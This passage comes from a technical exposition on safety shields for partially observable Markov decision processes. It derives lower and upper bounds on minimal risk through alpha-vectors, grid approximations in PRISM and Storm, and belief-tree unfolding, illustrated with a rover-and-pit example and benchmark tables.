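A finite horizon makes the threshold question decidable because the shield has to consider only finitely many beliefs, but their number grows quickly. With four actions and five observations, each belief has up to 20 successors, and there are about 10¹³ possible histories of ten steps. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic result that, over a finite horizon, deciding whether a policy can achieve a given total reward is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem is among the hardest solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and researchers don't expect to find an algorithm that is fast on every instance.

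The structure of some POMDPs makes risk easier to compute. In a deterministic POMDP, the current state and action determine the next state and observation, so the only uncertainty is about the initial state. The agent can therefore reach only finitely many beliefs. A shield can treat each belief as a visible state and calculate its risk exactly, although there may be exponentially many beliefs.

Fijalkow and colleagues introduce a broader class, posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. An agent that has identified the state therefore never loses track of it. The rover's chamber belongs to this class because the pit doesn't move while the rover scans. So does a robot that always sees its position but doesn't know which of several floor plans is correct. The four-cell corridor doesn't belong, because a robot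 that moves east from cell 1 and sees no goal may be in cell 2 or, after a failed move, still in cell 1.

For posterior-deterministic POMDPs, Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the largest probability of reaching a target. The algorithm is useful for a shield whose specification includes a goal, such as getting out of the chamber with probability at least 0.95. It is less useful for a shield that only has to avoid bad states, because the minimal risk can be approximated in every POMDP.

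*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies models in which the agent is sure to learn the exact state again and again. For several types of specification, analysing a finite model of belief supports is then enough to decide whether a policy succeeds with probability 1. This analysis can't determine whether a policy meets a threshold between 0 and 1, because belief supports leave out the probabilities.

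### How risk changes with the belief

Since exact answers are so hard to get, a shield needs ways to extend what it knows about one belief to others. These rest on a simple property of fixed policies. Let π be a policy that chooses actions from the observations received from now on, and let α(s) be its risk if the current hidden state is s. The policy cannot see s, so it follows the same rule in every state, and its risk from belief b is the average

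Σₛ b(s) · α(s)

Planning researchers call the list of numbers α(s) an alpha-vector. For example, when the rover is at a lead of 1, the policy of scanning until one side leads by three has a risk of 0.0290 if the pit is on the currently leading side and 0.0833 if it is on the other. Under the belief, these cases have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, so the average risk is 0.0371, the minimal risk found earlier.

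The minimal risk at a belief is the smallest of these averages over all policies. Bertrand and colleagues recall that a policy with the minimal risk always exists when the number of actions is finite, and that it can choose its actions from the current belief alone. Each policy's risk is a linear function of the belief, and the minimum of linear functions is concave:

r*(t·b + (1−t)·c) ≥ t·r*(b) + (1−t)·r*(c)

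for any beliefs b and c and any t between 0 and 1. The inequality has an intuitive reading. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the state is drawn from b or from c. An agent that learns the result can choose the best policy for each case, while an agent that doesn't has to use one policy for both. The first agent's risk is the right-hand side, and it cannot be higher than the second agent's, because an agent can always ignore information.

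Minimal risk is concave, so interpolating linearly between exact risks gives a lower bound, which can justify blocking an action but not allowing one. For example, the rover's minimal risk is zero when it knows where the pit is and 0.0468 when both sides are equally likely. A straight line between these points gives 0.0028 at a lead of 2, but the true minimal risk there is 0.0208.

Linearity also limits how fast the risk can change. The total variation distance between two beliefs is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

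TV(b,c) = ½ Σₛ |b(s) − c(s)|

It measures how much probability has to move to turn one belief into the other. The minimal risk changes by no more than this distance:

|r*(b) − r*(c)| ≤ TV(b,c)

To prove the inequality, let π be a safest policy for c, with alpha-vector α. Starting from b, π has risk r*(c) + Σₛ (b(s) − c(s)) · α(s). Every α(s) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most the total of the positive differences, which is TV(b,c). The minimal risk r*(b) is no higher than the risk of π from b, so it exceeds r*(c) by at most TV(b,c). Swapping b and c proves the other direction. The inequality also holds for the action risk r*(b,a), because "take a, then follow π" is a fixed policy.

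A shield can use this inequality to reuse earlier risk bounds. If it has shown that an action's risk is at most 0.03 at b, then with λ = 0.05 it can allow that action at every belief within a distance of 0.02. The inequality is exact for some actions. When the rover's lead goes from 0 to 1, its belief moves by 0.35 and the risk of the better exit falls by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.15. The inequality is very loose for scanning, whose risk falls by less than 0.01.

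A sharper version multiplies the distance by the difference between the largest and smallest entries of α. If the rover ignores all earlier scans and makes new ones until one side leads by three, the risk is 0.0468 whichever side the pit is on. Both entries of α are therefore 0.0468, so their difference is zero and 0.0468 is an upper bound on the minimal risk at every belief.

### Allow, block or keep calculating

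Suppose a shield has a lower bound L(b,a) and an upper bound U(b,a) on the action risk. It can then reach one of three decisions:

- allow a if U(b,a) ≤ λ
- block a if L(b,a) > λ
- leave a unresolved if L(b,a) ≤ λ < U(b,a)

Whether the shield permits the rover's first scan depends on how much computation is done. Looking further ahead raises the lower bound, and a better policy for after the scan reduces the upper bound.

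| Lower bound | Upper bound | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0297 (3 steps) | 0.1585 (leave after one scan) | unresolved | unresolved | unresolved | unresolved |
| 0.0367 (4 steps) | 0.0559 (leave at a lead of 2) | block | unresolved | unresolved | allow |
| 0.0462 (10 steps) | 0.0468 (leave at a lead of 3) | block | block | allow | allow |

The shield needs the least computation when the threshold is far from the true risk of 0.0468. A threshold of 0.0465 would still be unresolved in the last row, so the shield would have to look more than ten steps ahead to block the scan.

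When time runs out, the shield should block any unresolved action. This keeps every allowed action within the threshold but makes the shield less permissive. The designer should record these actions separately from those the lower bound has ruled out. If most blocked actions are unresolved, better bounds would make the shield more permissive. If most are provably too risky, the designer has to improve the sensors, change the task or accept a higher threshold, because better bounds won't help.

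The next-step risk, the h-step risk, the average of visible-state risks and the fast informed bound are all lower bounds, so none of them can justify allowing an action. A discounted risk is also a lower bound, because it gives less weight to later violations. Discounting makes a POMDP much easier to approximate, since events in the distant future hardly count, but with a discount factor of 0.95, a violation after 50 steps counts as only 0.08 of a violation. An estimate from a trained predictor may be too high or too low, so without a proven error bound it can't justify allowing or blocking an action.

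According to Fijalkow and colleagues, the model checkers PRISM and Storm compute sound lower and upper bounds for POMDPs, but in general these bounds are not guaranteed to converge to the true value. A shield can still use them because each bound is valid on its own, but it may leave some actions unresolved however long it runs.

### Upper bounds that always leave an action

An upper bound can be correct at every belief and still leave the shield with no action to allow. The constant bound of 0.0468 is an example. It is valid at every belief and lies below a threshold of 0.05, so the rover should be able to act. To test an action, however, the shield has to look one step ahead and apply the bound to the beliefs that may follow:

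U(b,a) = p(b,a) + Σₒ Pr(o and survival | a,b) · U(b′)

For the first scan this gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0468 = 0.0563, which is above the threshold. Each exit has a risk of 0.5, so the shield blocks all three actions. The constant bound comes from a policy that counts scan results, but after each scan the bound assumes that the count starts again from zero. The calculation therefore includes the scan's risk but leaves out the information gained from it.

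An inductive upper bound doesn't have this problem. A function U with values between 0 and 1 is inductive if at every belief b some action a satisfies

U(b,a) ≤ U(b)

In other words, at least one action keeps the bound from rising on average, counting a violation as 1. For the rover, the designer can get such a bound by using a separate alpha-vector for each lead instead of restarting the count. The bound for scanning at the start is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0371 = 0.0468, so the shield allows it.

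Any inductive function is an upper bound on the minimal risk. The proof is by induction on the number of steps, using the policy that always takes an action satisfying the inequality. Its risk within zero steps is 0, which is at most U(b). If its risk within h steps is at most U at every belief, then its risk within h + 1 steps is at most U(b,a), and so at most U(b). The bound therefore holds for every number of steps, and hence for the whole run, even though the designer only has to check one step at each belief.

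Such a check does not work for lower bounds. If an agent can only wait harmlessly, its true risk is zero, yet the constant 0.9 would pass the check as a lower bound. Lower bounds need a different justification, such as computing the risk over a finite horizon or for an agent with better information.

Taking the smaller of two inductive bounds at each belief gives another inductive bound. At each belief, the action that preserves the smaller bound still works, because replacing the bounds on later beliefs with smaller numbers cannot increase the average. A set of policies also gives an inductive bound if it contains each policy's continuation after every possible observation. To meet this condition, a set containing the policy "scan once, then leave by the side the scan did not indicate" must also contain the two policies of leaving immediately by the left or the right exit.

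With an inductive bound, the shield can always find a next action. If U(b) ≤ λ, some action has U(b,a) ≤ λ and passes the test. After an unlucky observation, U at the new belief may exceed λ, and the test may then block every action. Even then, some action preserves the bound, and the fallback policy can take it.

With λ = 0.04, this happens to the rover when a scan allowed at a lead of 1, with a risk of 0.0371, brings the lead back to 0. The shield blocks all three actions there, and the fallback policy scans again. The guarantee made at the lead of 1 still holds, because 0.0371 already includes the chance of a contradictory result and the higher risk that follows it.

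## Bounding risk with a grid of beliefs

A POMDP has infinitely many beliefs, but a program can calculate the risk at a finite grid of them and estimate the risk at the others by averaging. Lovejoy proposed this method for planning problems in 1991. Norman, Parker and Zou (2017) added it to the model checker PRISM in *Verification and control of partially observable probabilistic systems*, and Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020) added it to another model checker, Storm, in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*. A shield designer can use either tool, but the estimate of minimal risk is never too high and usually too low, so on its own it can justify blocking an action but not allowing one.

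### Building the finite model

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a finite set of beliefs, the grid. It has to include certainty about each hidden state, so that every belief is a weighted average of grid beliefs.
2. For each grid belief b and action a, calculate the next-step risk p(b,a) and, with Bayes' rule, the new belief b′ after each possible observation.
3. Most new beliefs fall between grid beliefs. Write b′ as a weighted average of nearby grid beliefs c₁, c₂, …, its neighbours, with weights w₁, w₂, …. Then replace the move to b′ with a random move that leads to cᵢ with probability wᵢ.
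4. Solve the resulting model. Its states are the grid beliefs, and the agent can see which one it is in, so this is an ordinary MDP.

The grid risk G therefore satisfies the same equations as the minimal risk, except that an average over neighbours takes the place of the risk at b′:

G(b,a) = p(b,a) + Σₒ Pr(o and survival | a,b) · Σᵢ wᵢ · G(cᵢ)

G(b) = minₐ G(b,a)

A solver starts with G = 0 everywhere and applies the equations repeatedly until the values converge. At run time, the first equation also gives G(b,a) for a belief b off the grid.

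The smallest possible grid contains only the beliefs that assign probability 1 to a single state. *Discretized Approximations for POMDP with Average Cost* (Yu and Bertsekas, 2012) points out that this grid reproduces the QMDP approximation, which is the average of visible-state risks. Adding grid points improves on that average.

### Finding the neighbours

Lovejoy's grid is regular. At resolution M, it contains every belief whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/M. For n hidden states, the number of such beliefs is

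(M + n − 1)! / (M! · (n − 1)!)

At resolution 12, this gives 91 beliefs for 3 states, 293,930 for 10 and 141,120,525 for 20.

Only states that share an observation count towards n. In the models that PRISM and Storm accept, each state produces one fixed observation, so the agent always knows that it is in one of the states that produce the latest observation. A model with 900 states, in groups of three that share an observation, needs 300 × 91 = 27,300 grid points, far fewer than a model with ten states that all share one observation. A designer can convert a model with random observations, such as the rover's scan results, into this form by making the latest observation part of the state.

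To find the neighbours of a belief, Lovejoy used Freudenthal triangulation, which divides the space of beliefs into small cells with grid points as corners: intervals for two states, triangles for three, and their higher-dimensional equivalents for more. Take three states with probabilities 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and let M be 4. The calculation runs as follows:

- For each state, add its probability to those of the states after it and multiply by M. This gives 4, 1.8 and 0.6.
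- Round down to 4, 1 and 0. The fractional parts are 0, 0.8 and 0.6.
- Raise the rounded numbers by 1, one at a time, in decreasing order of their fractional parts. This gives three lists: (4, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (4, 2, 1).
- Turn each list back into a belief by subtracting from each number the one after it and dividing by M. The neighbours are (0.75, 0.25, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).
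- The weights are the gaps between the fractional parts, counting down from 1 to 0: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and 0.6.

The weighted average of the three neighbours is the original belief. A belief over n states has at most n neighbours, and finding them mainly requires sorting n numbers, so the method is fast even when the grid is very large.

### Why the grid underestimates minimal risk

Replacing b′ with a random neighbour gives the agent information it doesn't have in reality, like the coin flip used to show that minimal risk is concave. In the grid model, the agent sees which neighbour it has moved to and can choose a different continuation for each. Yu and Bertsekas prove their lower bound this way.

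The extra information helps an agent that is trying to reach the bad states, so the grid overestimates the maximal probability of reaching them. It also helps an agent that is trying to avoid them, so the grid underestimates the minimal probability.

Bork and colleagues explain their method for the maximal probability of disaster, because they ask whether every policy keeps that probability at or below a threshold. That is the right question about an intruder who has to guess a secret, for example, and an overestimate is the cautious answer. If a grid showed that the maximal probability was at most λ, an agent would need no shield, since nothing it did could exceed the permitted risk. But the rover's maximal probability is 1, because a scan will eventually destroy it if it scans forever.

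Planning papers usually maximise a reward, so they too describe the grid's answer as an upper bound. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) does so when it restates Lovejoy's result. For minimal risk, the grid's answer is a lower bound, so a designer who reuses that description will get the direction wrong. Storm swaps its lower and upper bounds when the user asks for a minimum.

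The rover shows how large the error can be. Describe its belief by the probability that the pit is on the left, and use the grid {0, 1/2, 1}. At 0 and 1 the rover knows where the pit is and leaves safely, so the grid risk is zero. A scan from 1/2 leads to 0.85 or 0.15, and by symmetry it is enough to follow 0.85. This belief lies between 1/2 and 1 and equals 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.7 × 1. Writing x for the grid risk at 1/2,

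x = 0.01 + 0.99 · (0.3x + 0.7 · 0)

which gives x ≈ 0.0142, less than a third of the true 0.0468. In the grid model, a single scan tells the rover exactly where the pit is with probability 0.7. A shield with λ = 0.03 that treated 0.0142 as the risk would wrongly allow the scan.

| Grid | Points | Grid risk of the first scan | Compared with λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1 | 2 | 0.0100 | below |
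| Resolution 2 | 3 | 0.0142 | below |
| Resolution 4 | 5 | 0.0215 | below |
| Resolution 8 | 9 | 0.0308 | above |

The first three grids don't determine whether the true risk exceeds this threshold. The last one proves that it is above 0.03, so the shield can block the scan.

Yu and Bertsekas get a tighter lower bound from the same grid points. Their scheme averages over the neighbours of the current belief instead of those of the next belief, so the agent learns which neighbour applies only after it has chosen its action. With the three-point grid, this raises the lower bound on the risk of the first scan from 0.0142 to 0.0241.

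In larger models, a grid can miss the risk entirely. In Crypt, a 1,972-state benchmark used by Bork and colleagues, the minimal probability of reaching a target state is 0.33, but the grid at resolution 4 gives 0. In a larger version, the true minimum is 0.2, and the grid still gives 0 at resolution 12, after exploring about two million beliefs. If the target states were disasters, a shield that relied on the grid would calculate the minimum risk as 0.

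### Evaluating the grid's policy on the real model

The simplest repair is to keep the grid's policy and discard its risk estimate, which is how Norman and colleagues get the second of their two bounds. Their program follows the real beliefs, without rounding them to the grid, and at each one picks the action that looks best according to the grid values. It then calculates this policy's risk in the original model. The risk of any fixed policy is an upper bound on the minimal risk, so the bound holds however poor the grid is.

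For the rover, even the three-point grid finds the safest policy. At a lead of 2, the grid estimates a risk of 0.0109 for another scan and 0.0302 for the better exit, so the rover scans. At a lead of 3, the rover leaves. Evaluating this policy gives a risk of exactly 0.0468, so the upper bound is exact even though the grid's own estimate was wrong by a factor of three. Since 0.0468 is below λ = 0.05, the shield can allow the scan.

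Norman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a maze. A robot starts at a random location, sees only the walls around it, and tries to reach a target in as few moves as possible on average. In a version with 14 states, they obtained these bounds on the smallest expected number of moves:

| Resolution | Grid points | Lower bound (grid) | Upper bound (policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 4.3846 | infinite |
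| 3 | 74 | 4.8718 | 5.3077 |
| 4 | 150 | 4.8846 | 5.3077 |
| 5 | 283 | 5.0708 | 5.3077 |
| 6 | 501 | 5.3077 | 5.3077 |

The policy is already optimal at resolution 3, but confirming this with the lower bound takes almost seven times as many grid points. In simulations on three toy problems, Yu and Bertsekas also found that policies from very coarse grids were close to optimal.

The infinite bound at resolution 2 shows why the evaluation is necessary. The policy from that grid looked good in the grid model but sometimes never reached the target in the real maze. Similarly, a bad grid could lead the rover to scan forever. The risk computed on the grid would still look small, but the evaluation would return a risk of 1, so the shield would block the action.

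A shield needs upper bounds at every belief that may arise, and the evaluation can provide them with little extra computation. The extracted policy has a finite memory, which in the rover example only has to store the current lead. For each memory state, the program records the policy's risk from each hidden state, which gives one alpha-vector per memory state. These vectors cover all of the policy's continuations, so the smallest average among them is an inductive upper bound. If the real beliefs under the policy never repeat, the program must eventually stop following them and use a cut-off.

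### Adding an error term for a finite horizon

If the threshold limits the risk over H steps, the designer can keep the grid's estimate and add its largest possible error. This error depends on the mesh ε, the greatest distance between any belief and a neighbour used in its average. Yu and Bertsekas define the mesh this way for a general distance; here the distance is total variation.

Let rₕ be the true minimal risk within h steps and Gₕ the corresponding grid risk. The h-step risk, like the unlimited one, changes by at most the total variation distance between two beliefs. Suppose the grid risk for h steps is too low by at most eₕ at every grid belief, and consider one more step, which leads to a belief b′. The true risk at b′ exceeds the true risk at each neighbour by at most ε, so it exceeds their average by at most ε:

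rₕ(b′) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ · rₕ(cᵢ) + ε ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ · Gₕ(cᵢ) + eₕ + ε

The probabilities of the observations add up to at most 1, so averaging over them cannot increase the error. Each step therefore adds at most ε. With no steps left, both risks are zero and so is the error. After H steps the error is at most Hε, which gives

r*(b,a;H) ≤ G(b,a;H) + Hε

The shield can allow an action if the right-hand side is at most λ. This bound covers the risk of a run with no step limit only if every run ends within H steps.

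The error term assumes that the risk changes as fast as possible at every step, so keeping it small requires a fine grid. The rover's three-point grid has a mesh of 0.5, which makes the error term 1 after two steps. The true risk of the first scan within ten steps is 0.0462, which leaves 0.0038 for the error if λ is 0.05. A mesh of 0.00038 guarantees an error that small over ten steps, but it takes about 2,600 grid points for a problem with two hidden states, whereas three points were enough to find the safest policy.

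The regular grid becomes impractically large as the number of states grows. For n states and resolution M, Freudenthal triangulation has a mesh of at most n/(2M). With ten states, keeping the error over ten steps below 0.01 requires a mesh of 0.001 and therefore a resolution of 5,000, which gives a grid of about 5 × 10²⁷ points.

Such error terms remain useful in proofs. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) uses one for a related quantity, the probability that the agent becomes certain within T steps that it is in one of a chosen set of states. The paper rounds each belief to the nearest grid point with the same support instead of averaging over several neighbours. Rounding to a single point can raise or lower the value, so the result gives a bound only when combined with the error term. For ten states, ten steps and an error of 0.01, the paper's formula gives a grid resolution of 110,000.

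### Refining the grid where it matters

When the bounds are too far apart to decide, Norman and colleagues raise the grid's resolution everywhere and repeat the calculation. The estimate converges to the true value as the grid gets finer, but they warn that a single increase in resolution can make the bounds worse. Yu and Bertsekas saw this in one of their toy problems, where a grid with more points gave a less accurate estimate. They conclude that the position of the points matters as well as their number.

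The rover is another example. Its regular nine-point grid gives 0.0308. A different nine-point grid, made up of the beliefs at leads of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in both directions plus certainty about either side, gives the exact risk, 0.0468. The rover's safest policy never leaves these nine beliefs, so the grid needs no averaging.

*Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) describes several such irregular grids and notes that they need fewer points than Lovejoy's. However, finding a belief's neighbours takes more work. A belief may also be a weighted average of grid points in several ways. Each set of weights gives a valid lower bound on the risk, and linear programming can find the set that gives the highest bound.

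Bork and colleagues keep the regular grid but vary its resolution from one observation to another. Their program runs an abstraction-refinement loop in which it builds a rough finite model, solves it, refines the parts that seem to cause the error and repeats. The resolution starts at 3. After each round, the program scores every observation by how close its beliefs are to their neighbouring grid points. A belief on a grid point scores 1, and a belief with equal weights on all its neighbours scores 0. The program then doubles the resolution for observations with low scores. It concentrates on beliefs that a nearly optimal policy would reach and uses cut-offs elsewhere, which saves much work when most of the belief space is irrelevant.

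A shield can stop such a loop as soon as the grid's lower bound or an evaluated policy's upper bound settles the decision.

Bork and colleagues also tried a dynamic triangulation, which picks for each belief the resolution that gives it the fewest neighbours. The highest resolution is not always the best. For example, a belief that assigns probability 1/5 to each of five states lies exactly on the grid at resolution 5 but not at resolution 12. On the larger Crypt model, the ordinary refinement loop still had a lower bound of 0 after half an hour and about ten million beliefs. With dynamic triangulation, the loop found the exact minimum of 0.2 within the same time, and its final model had only 6,360 beliefs.

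### Storm and PRISM on benchmark problems

In 2020, Bork and colleagues compared Storm with PRISM on the benchmarks of Norman and colleagues, some variants with added uncertainty, and three new families of planning tasks. They limited each run to one hour and 32 gigabytes of memory. They tested both tools with fixed grids at resolutions 4 and 12, and also tested Storm with its refinement loop.

In Refuel, one of the new families, a robot must reach a target without seeing its own position and has to recharge on the way. The numbers below are upper bounds on the maximal probability of reaching the target. The lower bounds come from exploring real beliefs for a minute without a grid.

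| States | Lower bound | Storm, resolution 4 | Storm, resolution 12 | Storm, refinement for up to 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 (exact) |
| 470 | 0.45 | 0.76 | out of memory | 0.58 |
| 892 | 0.43 | 0.83 | out of memory | 0.87 |

On the smallest model, Storm needed less than a second at resolution 4 and about two seconds at resolution 12. An analysis that assumed visible states would have given a probability of 0.98, so the grid removed nearly all of that analysis's optimism. On the largest model, refinement did worse than the simple coarse grid.

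At resolution 12, PRISM ran out of memory on 14 of the 16 benchmark models with infinitely many reachable beliefs. The two it solved were both versions of a small maze. Bork and colleagues attribute Storm's advantage over PRISM partly to better engineering, but mainly to Storm building the model as it goes and storing only the grid points it reaches. On Nrp, a model of a security protocol with 125 states, both tools gave an upper bound of 0.22 at resolution 12. Storm used 965 beliefs and took less than a second, while PRISM used about 200,000 grid points and took 23 seconds.

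The Nrp model also shows that a grid may be unnecessary. Only 52 beliefs are reachable, and Storm can list them all and calculate the exact maximum, 0.12, in under a second. A designer should therefore check whether the set of reachable beliefs is finite before choosing a grid.

Refuel and Nrp are good evidence about speed and memory, but both concern maximal probabilities, for which the grid gives an upper bound. A shield concerns a minimal probability, for which the same calculation would give a lower bound. An upper bound on a minimum is harder to compute. Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022) later added this to Storm in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*. They combine cut-offs with belief clipping, a technique that uses grid points in a way that keeps the bound conservative.

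Clipping removes just enough probability from a belief b to leave a multiple of a grid belief c. If the removed part has total probability Δ, the agent can follow the safest policy for c. At worst, that policy fails whenever the state belongs to the removed part, so

r*(b) ≤ (1 − Δ) · r*(c) + Δ

After one scan, the rover's belief assigns probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 to the two sides. Clipping the 0.15 leaves a belief that puts the pit on one side with certainty. The risk from that belief is zero, so the risk after the scan is at most 0.15. The bound for the first scan is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.15 = 0.1585, the same as for a rover that leaves after one scan.

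In several of the 2022 experiments, the goal is to minimise an expected cost, which is closer to a shield's task. In one, a robot uses noisy sensors to decide which rocks to collect. Cut-offs alone gave an upper bound of 38 on the smallest expected cost, and clipping lowered it to 20, which matched the grid's lower bound. PRISM ran out of time or memory on this problem. On a network-scheduling problem, however, the policy that PRISM extracted from its grid had a cost of 3.2, which is optimal, while Storm's bound was 6.56 with or without clipping. In a larger version, the bounds were 6.79 for PRISM and 11.9 for Storm.

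Clipping also requires solving an optimisation problem for every belief it clips, and Bork and colleagues found that across all the benchmarks it generally did not improve on cut-offs alone. The network results support the older repair, which is to extract the grid's policy and evaluate it on the real model. Where a grid fits into memory, a designer should try this before anything more elaborate.

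## Unfolding the belief tree to a finite depth

A grid has to cover the whole belief space, but a shield only has to judge the actions available at one belief. Unfolding starts from that belief and follows every possible sequence of actions and observations over the next n steps. It works with exact beliefs, so it doesn't need to average over neighbours. The only approximation is the value the program assigns, at the end of the n steps, to everything that could happen later.

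### Building the tree and choosing the leaf values

The procedure has five steps:

1. Start from the current belief b. For each action a, calculate the next-step risk p(b,a) and the new belief after each observation that the agent could receive if it survives.
2. Do the same for the new beliefs, and continue until the tree is n actions deep. The beliefs at the bottom are the leaves.
3. Give each leaf a value, which stands for the risk from there on.
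4. Work back up to the root. At each belief, calculate the value of every action from the values below it and keep the smallest.
5. Compare the value of each first action with λ.

With V₀ for the leaf values, the fourth step uses these equations:

Vₖ(b,a) = p(b,a) + Σₒ Pr(o and survival | a,b) · Vₖ₋₁(b′)

Vₖ(b) = minₐ Vₖ(b,a)

The results at the root are lower bounds if no leaf value exceeds the true minimal risk at that leaf, and upper bounds if no leaf value is below it. Setting every leaf to zero gives a lower bound equal to the n-step risk. Setting every leaf to one gives an upper bound, because it counts every unfinished run as a violation. Using the risk of a fallback policy at the leaves also gives an upper bound, usually a much tighter one.

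A leaf should have value zero in both calculations if the agent can avoid the bad states with certainty from there. Without this exception, setting leaves to one would count a rover that has left the chamber safely as a violation, and the upper bound would be 1 at every depth. The program can recognise these leaves by checking their belief supports against the list of winning supports that a support-based shield uses.

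The lower bound can also start from leaf values above zero. In their 2020 work on grids, Bork and colleagues suggest using the average of the visible-state values at each leaf, which is a lower bound on the minimal risk. In the rover example this average is still zero, because a rover that could see the pit would leave without risk. But if falling rocks destroyed 2% of rovers at either exit, the average at each leaf would be 0.02, and the one-step lower bound for scanning would rise from 0.0100 to 0.0298.

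### The rover's bounds at increasing depth

The simplest fallback policy for the rover is to leave by the exit that is more likely to be safe. Its risk is 0.5 at a lead of 0, 0.15 at a lead of 1 and 0.0302 at a lead of 2. A tree of depth 1 therefore gives an upper bound of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.15 = 0.1585 for the first scan.

Depth 2 gives 0.1585 again. If a second scan agrees with the first, the rover takes the same exit it would have taken anyway. If the scans disagree, both exits are equally risky. On average the better exit still has a risk of 0.15, so the second scan only adds the risk of scanning.

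Depth 3 allows two more scans after the first. If the second scan agrees with the first, the rover leaves at a risk of 0.0302. If it disagrees, the rover scans a third time and then leaves, at a total risk of 0.1585. The value at a lead of 1 is then 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.745 × 0.0302 + 0.255 × 0.1585) = 0.0723, and the bound for the first scan falls to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0723 = 0.0816.

| Depth | Lower bound (leaf value 0) | Upper bound (leaf value 1) | Upper bound (take the likelier safe exit) |
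|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 1.0000 | 0.1585 |
| 2 | 0.0199 | 0.1585 | 0.1585 |
| 3 | 0.0297 | 0.1585 | 0.0816 |
| 5 | 0.0404 | 0.0816 | 0.0598 |
| 7 | 0.0444 | 0.0598 | 0.0516 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0516 | 0.0486 |

With λ = 0.05, the shield needs a tree of depth 9 before it can allow the scan. If the leaves instead use the risk of a better fallback policy, which scans until one side leads by three, a tree of depth 1 gives the exact answer, 0.0468.

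Unfolding the tree deeper never loosens the upper bound if the leaf values are inductive, and both kinds of upper leaf value in the table are inductive.

The lower-bound column also shows that a finite-horizon test can allow a run whose total risk exceeds λ. With λ = 0.03, a three-step shield allows the first scan at a calculated risk of 0.0297. Repeating the test at every step doesn't fix this, because each test looks only three steps ahead from the current belief. Whenever the scan results cancel out, the rover returns to a lead of 0, where the shield again calculates 0.0297 and allows a scan. No policy has a total risk below 0.0468, so even the safest agent exceeds 0.03 under this shield.

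### When the two bounds meet

Bertrand and colleagues study unfolding for Markov decision processes with infinitely many states. These include the belief MDP, whose states are the beliefs of a POMDP. They define an avoidance set, which contains every state with a minimal risk of zero, and merge it into a single safe state. A run is undecided while it has entered neither a bad state nor the avoidance set. For each depth n they compute two numbers:

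- the smallest probability, over all policies, of entering a bad state within n steps
- the smallest probability of entering a bad state within n steps or still being undecided after them

Unfolding the belief tree to a finite depth gives a lower and an upper bound on the true minimal risk. Setting the value of every undecided leaf to zero gives the lower bound, and setting it to one gives the upper bound. Leaves in the avoidance set have value zero in both cases. For any single policy, the two resulting probabilities differ by the probability that the policy reaches an undecided leaf. The gap between the bounds is therefore at most the largest such probability over all policies.

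A model is inf-decisive if, under every policy, the run eventually enters a bad state or the avoidance set with probability 1. ("Inf" is short for infimum, the lowest value that the policies can reach or approach.) Bertrand and colleagues prove that the gap then shrinks to zero if each state has finitely many actions. As n grows, the largest chance of being undecided after n steps approaches the largest chance of staying undecided forever. This limit is zero because some policy attains it, and in an inf-decisive model no policy has a positive chance of staying undecided forever.

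Without the condition on the number of actions, the n-step risk can stay below the true risk however large n is. In one counterexample, the agent chooses any number i, and disaster follows after exactly i steps. The agent can always choose a number larger than n, so the n-step risk is zero for every n, even though the true risk is 1.

The rover's chamber is inf-decisive, since the rover either leaves or scans until a scan destroys it. A rover that only scans is still undecided after n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the general inequality guarantees a gap below 0.01 only after 459 steps. The actual gap falls below 0.01 at depth 8, even when the leaves are assigned a value of one.

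The gap between the bounds may never close if the agent can move away from danger without ever becoming certainly safe. Bertrand and colleagues show this with a random walk. With illustrative numbers, suppose the agent starts one step from a cliff, and each step takes it one place further away with probability 2/3 and one place closer with probability 1/3. It can also jump at any time, which kills it with probability 0.6 and otherwise makes it permanently safe. An agent that keeps walking has a 0.5 chance of ever falling, so the minimal risk is at most 0.5. But however far it walks from the cliff, it is still outside the avoidance set. Only the jump leads there, so the upper bound is 0.6 at every depth.

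### Keeping each belief only once

A tree treats every history separately, even when two histories lead to the same belief. Bertrand and colleagues describe a second scheme, which collects all the states reachable within n steps into a finite model, called a slice. The program solves the slice without a step limit, so the agent can move around inside it indefinitely. A run that leaves the slice counts as safe in the lower bound and as a violation in the upper bound.

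For the rover, the slice contains the leads up to n in either direction. It gives much better bounds than a tree of the same depth:

| Depth | Tree, with leaf values 0 and 1 | Slice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 to 1.0000 | 0.0265 to 0.1585 |
| 2 | 0.0199 to 0.1585 | 0.0415 to 0.0559 |
| 3 | 0.0297 to 0.1585 | exactly 0.0468 |

At depth 3, the slice contains every lead that the safest policy uses. The rover can return to a lead of 0 any number of times without reaching the edge of the model.

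Bertrand and colleagues prove that slices never give worse bounds than trees of the same depth. For minimal risk in models with finite branching, they also prove that the slice bounds converge only where the tree bounds do. A slice can therefore save a lot of computation, but it doesn't make the bounds converge in a model like the random walk. The savings depend on beliefs repeating exactly. The rover's beliefs repeat because opposite scan results cancel, but in many POMDPs almost every history gives a new belief, so the slice grows nearly as fast as the tree.

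### Why the gap can be closed for every POMDP

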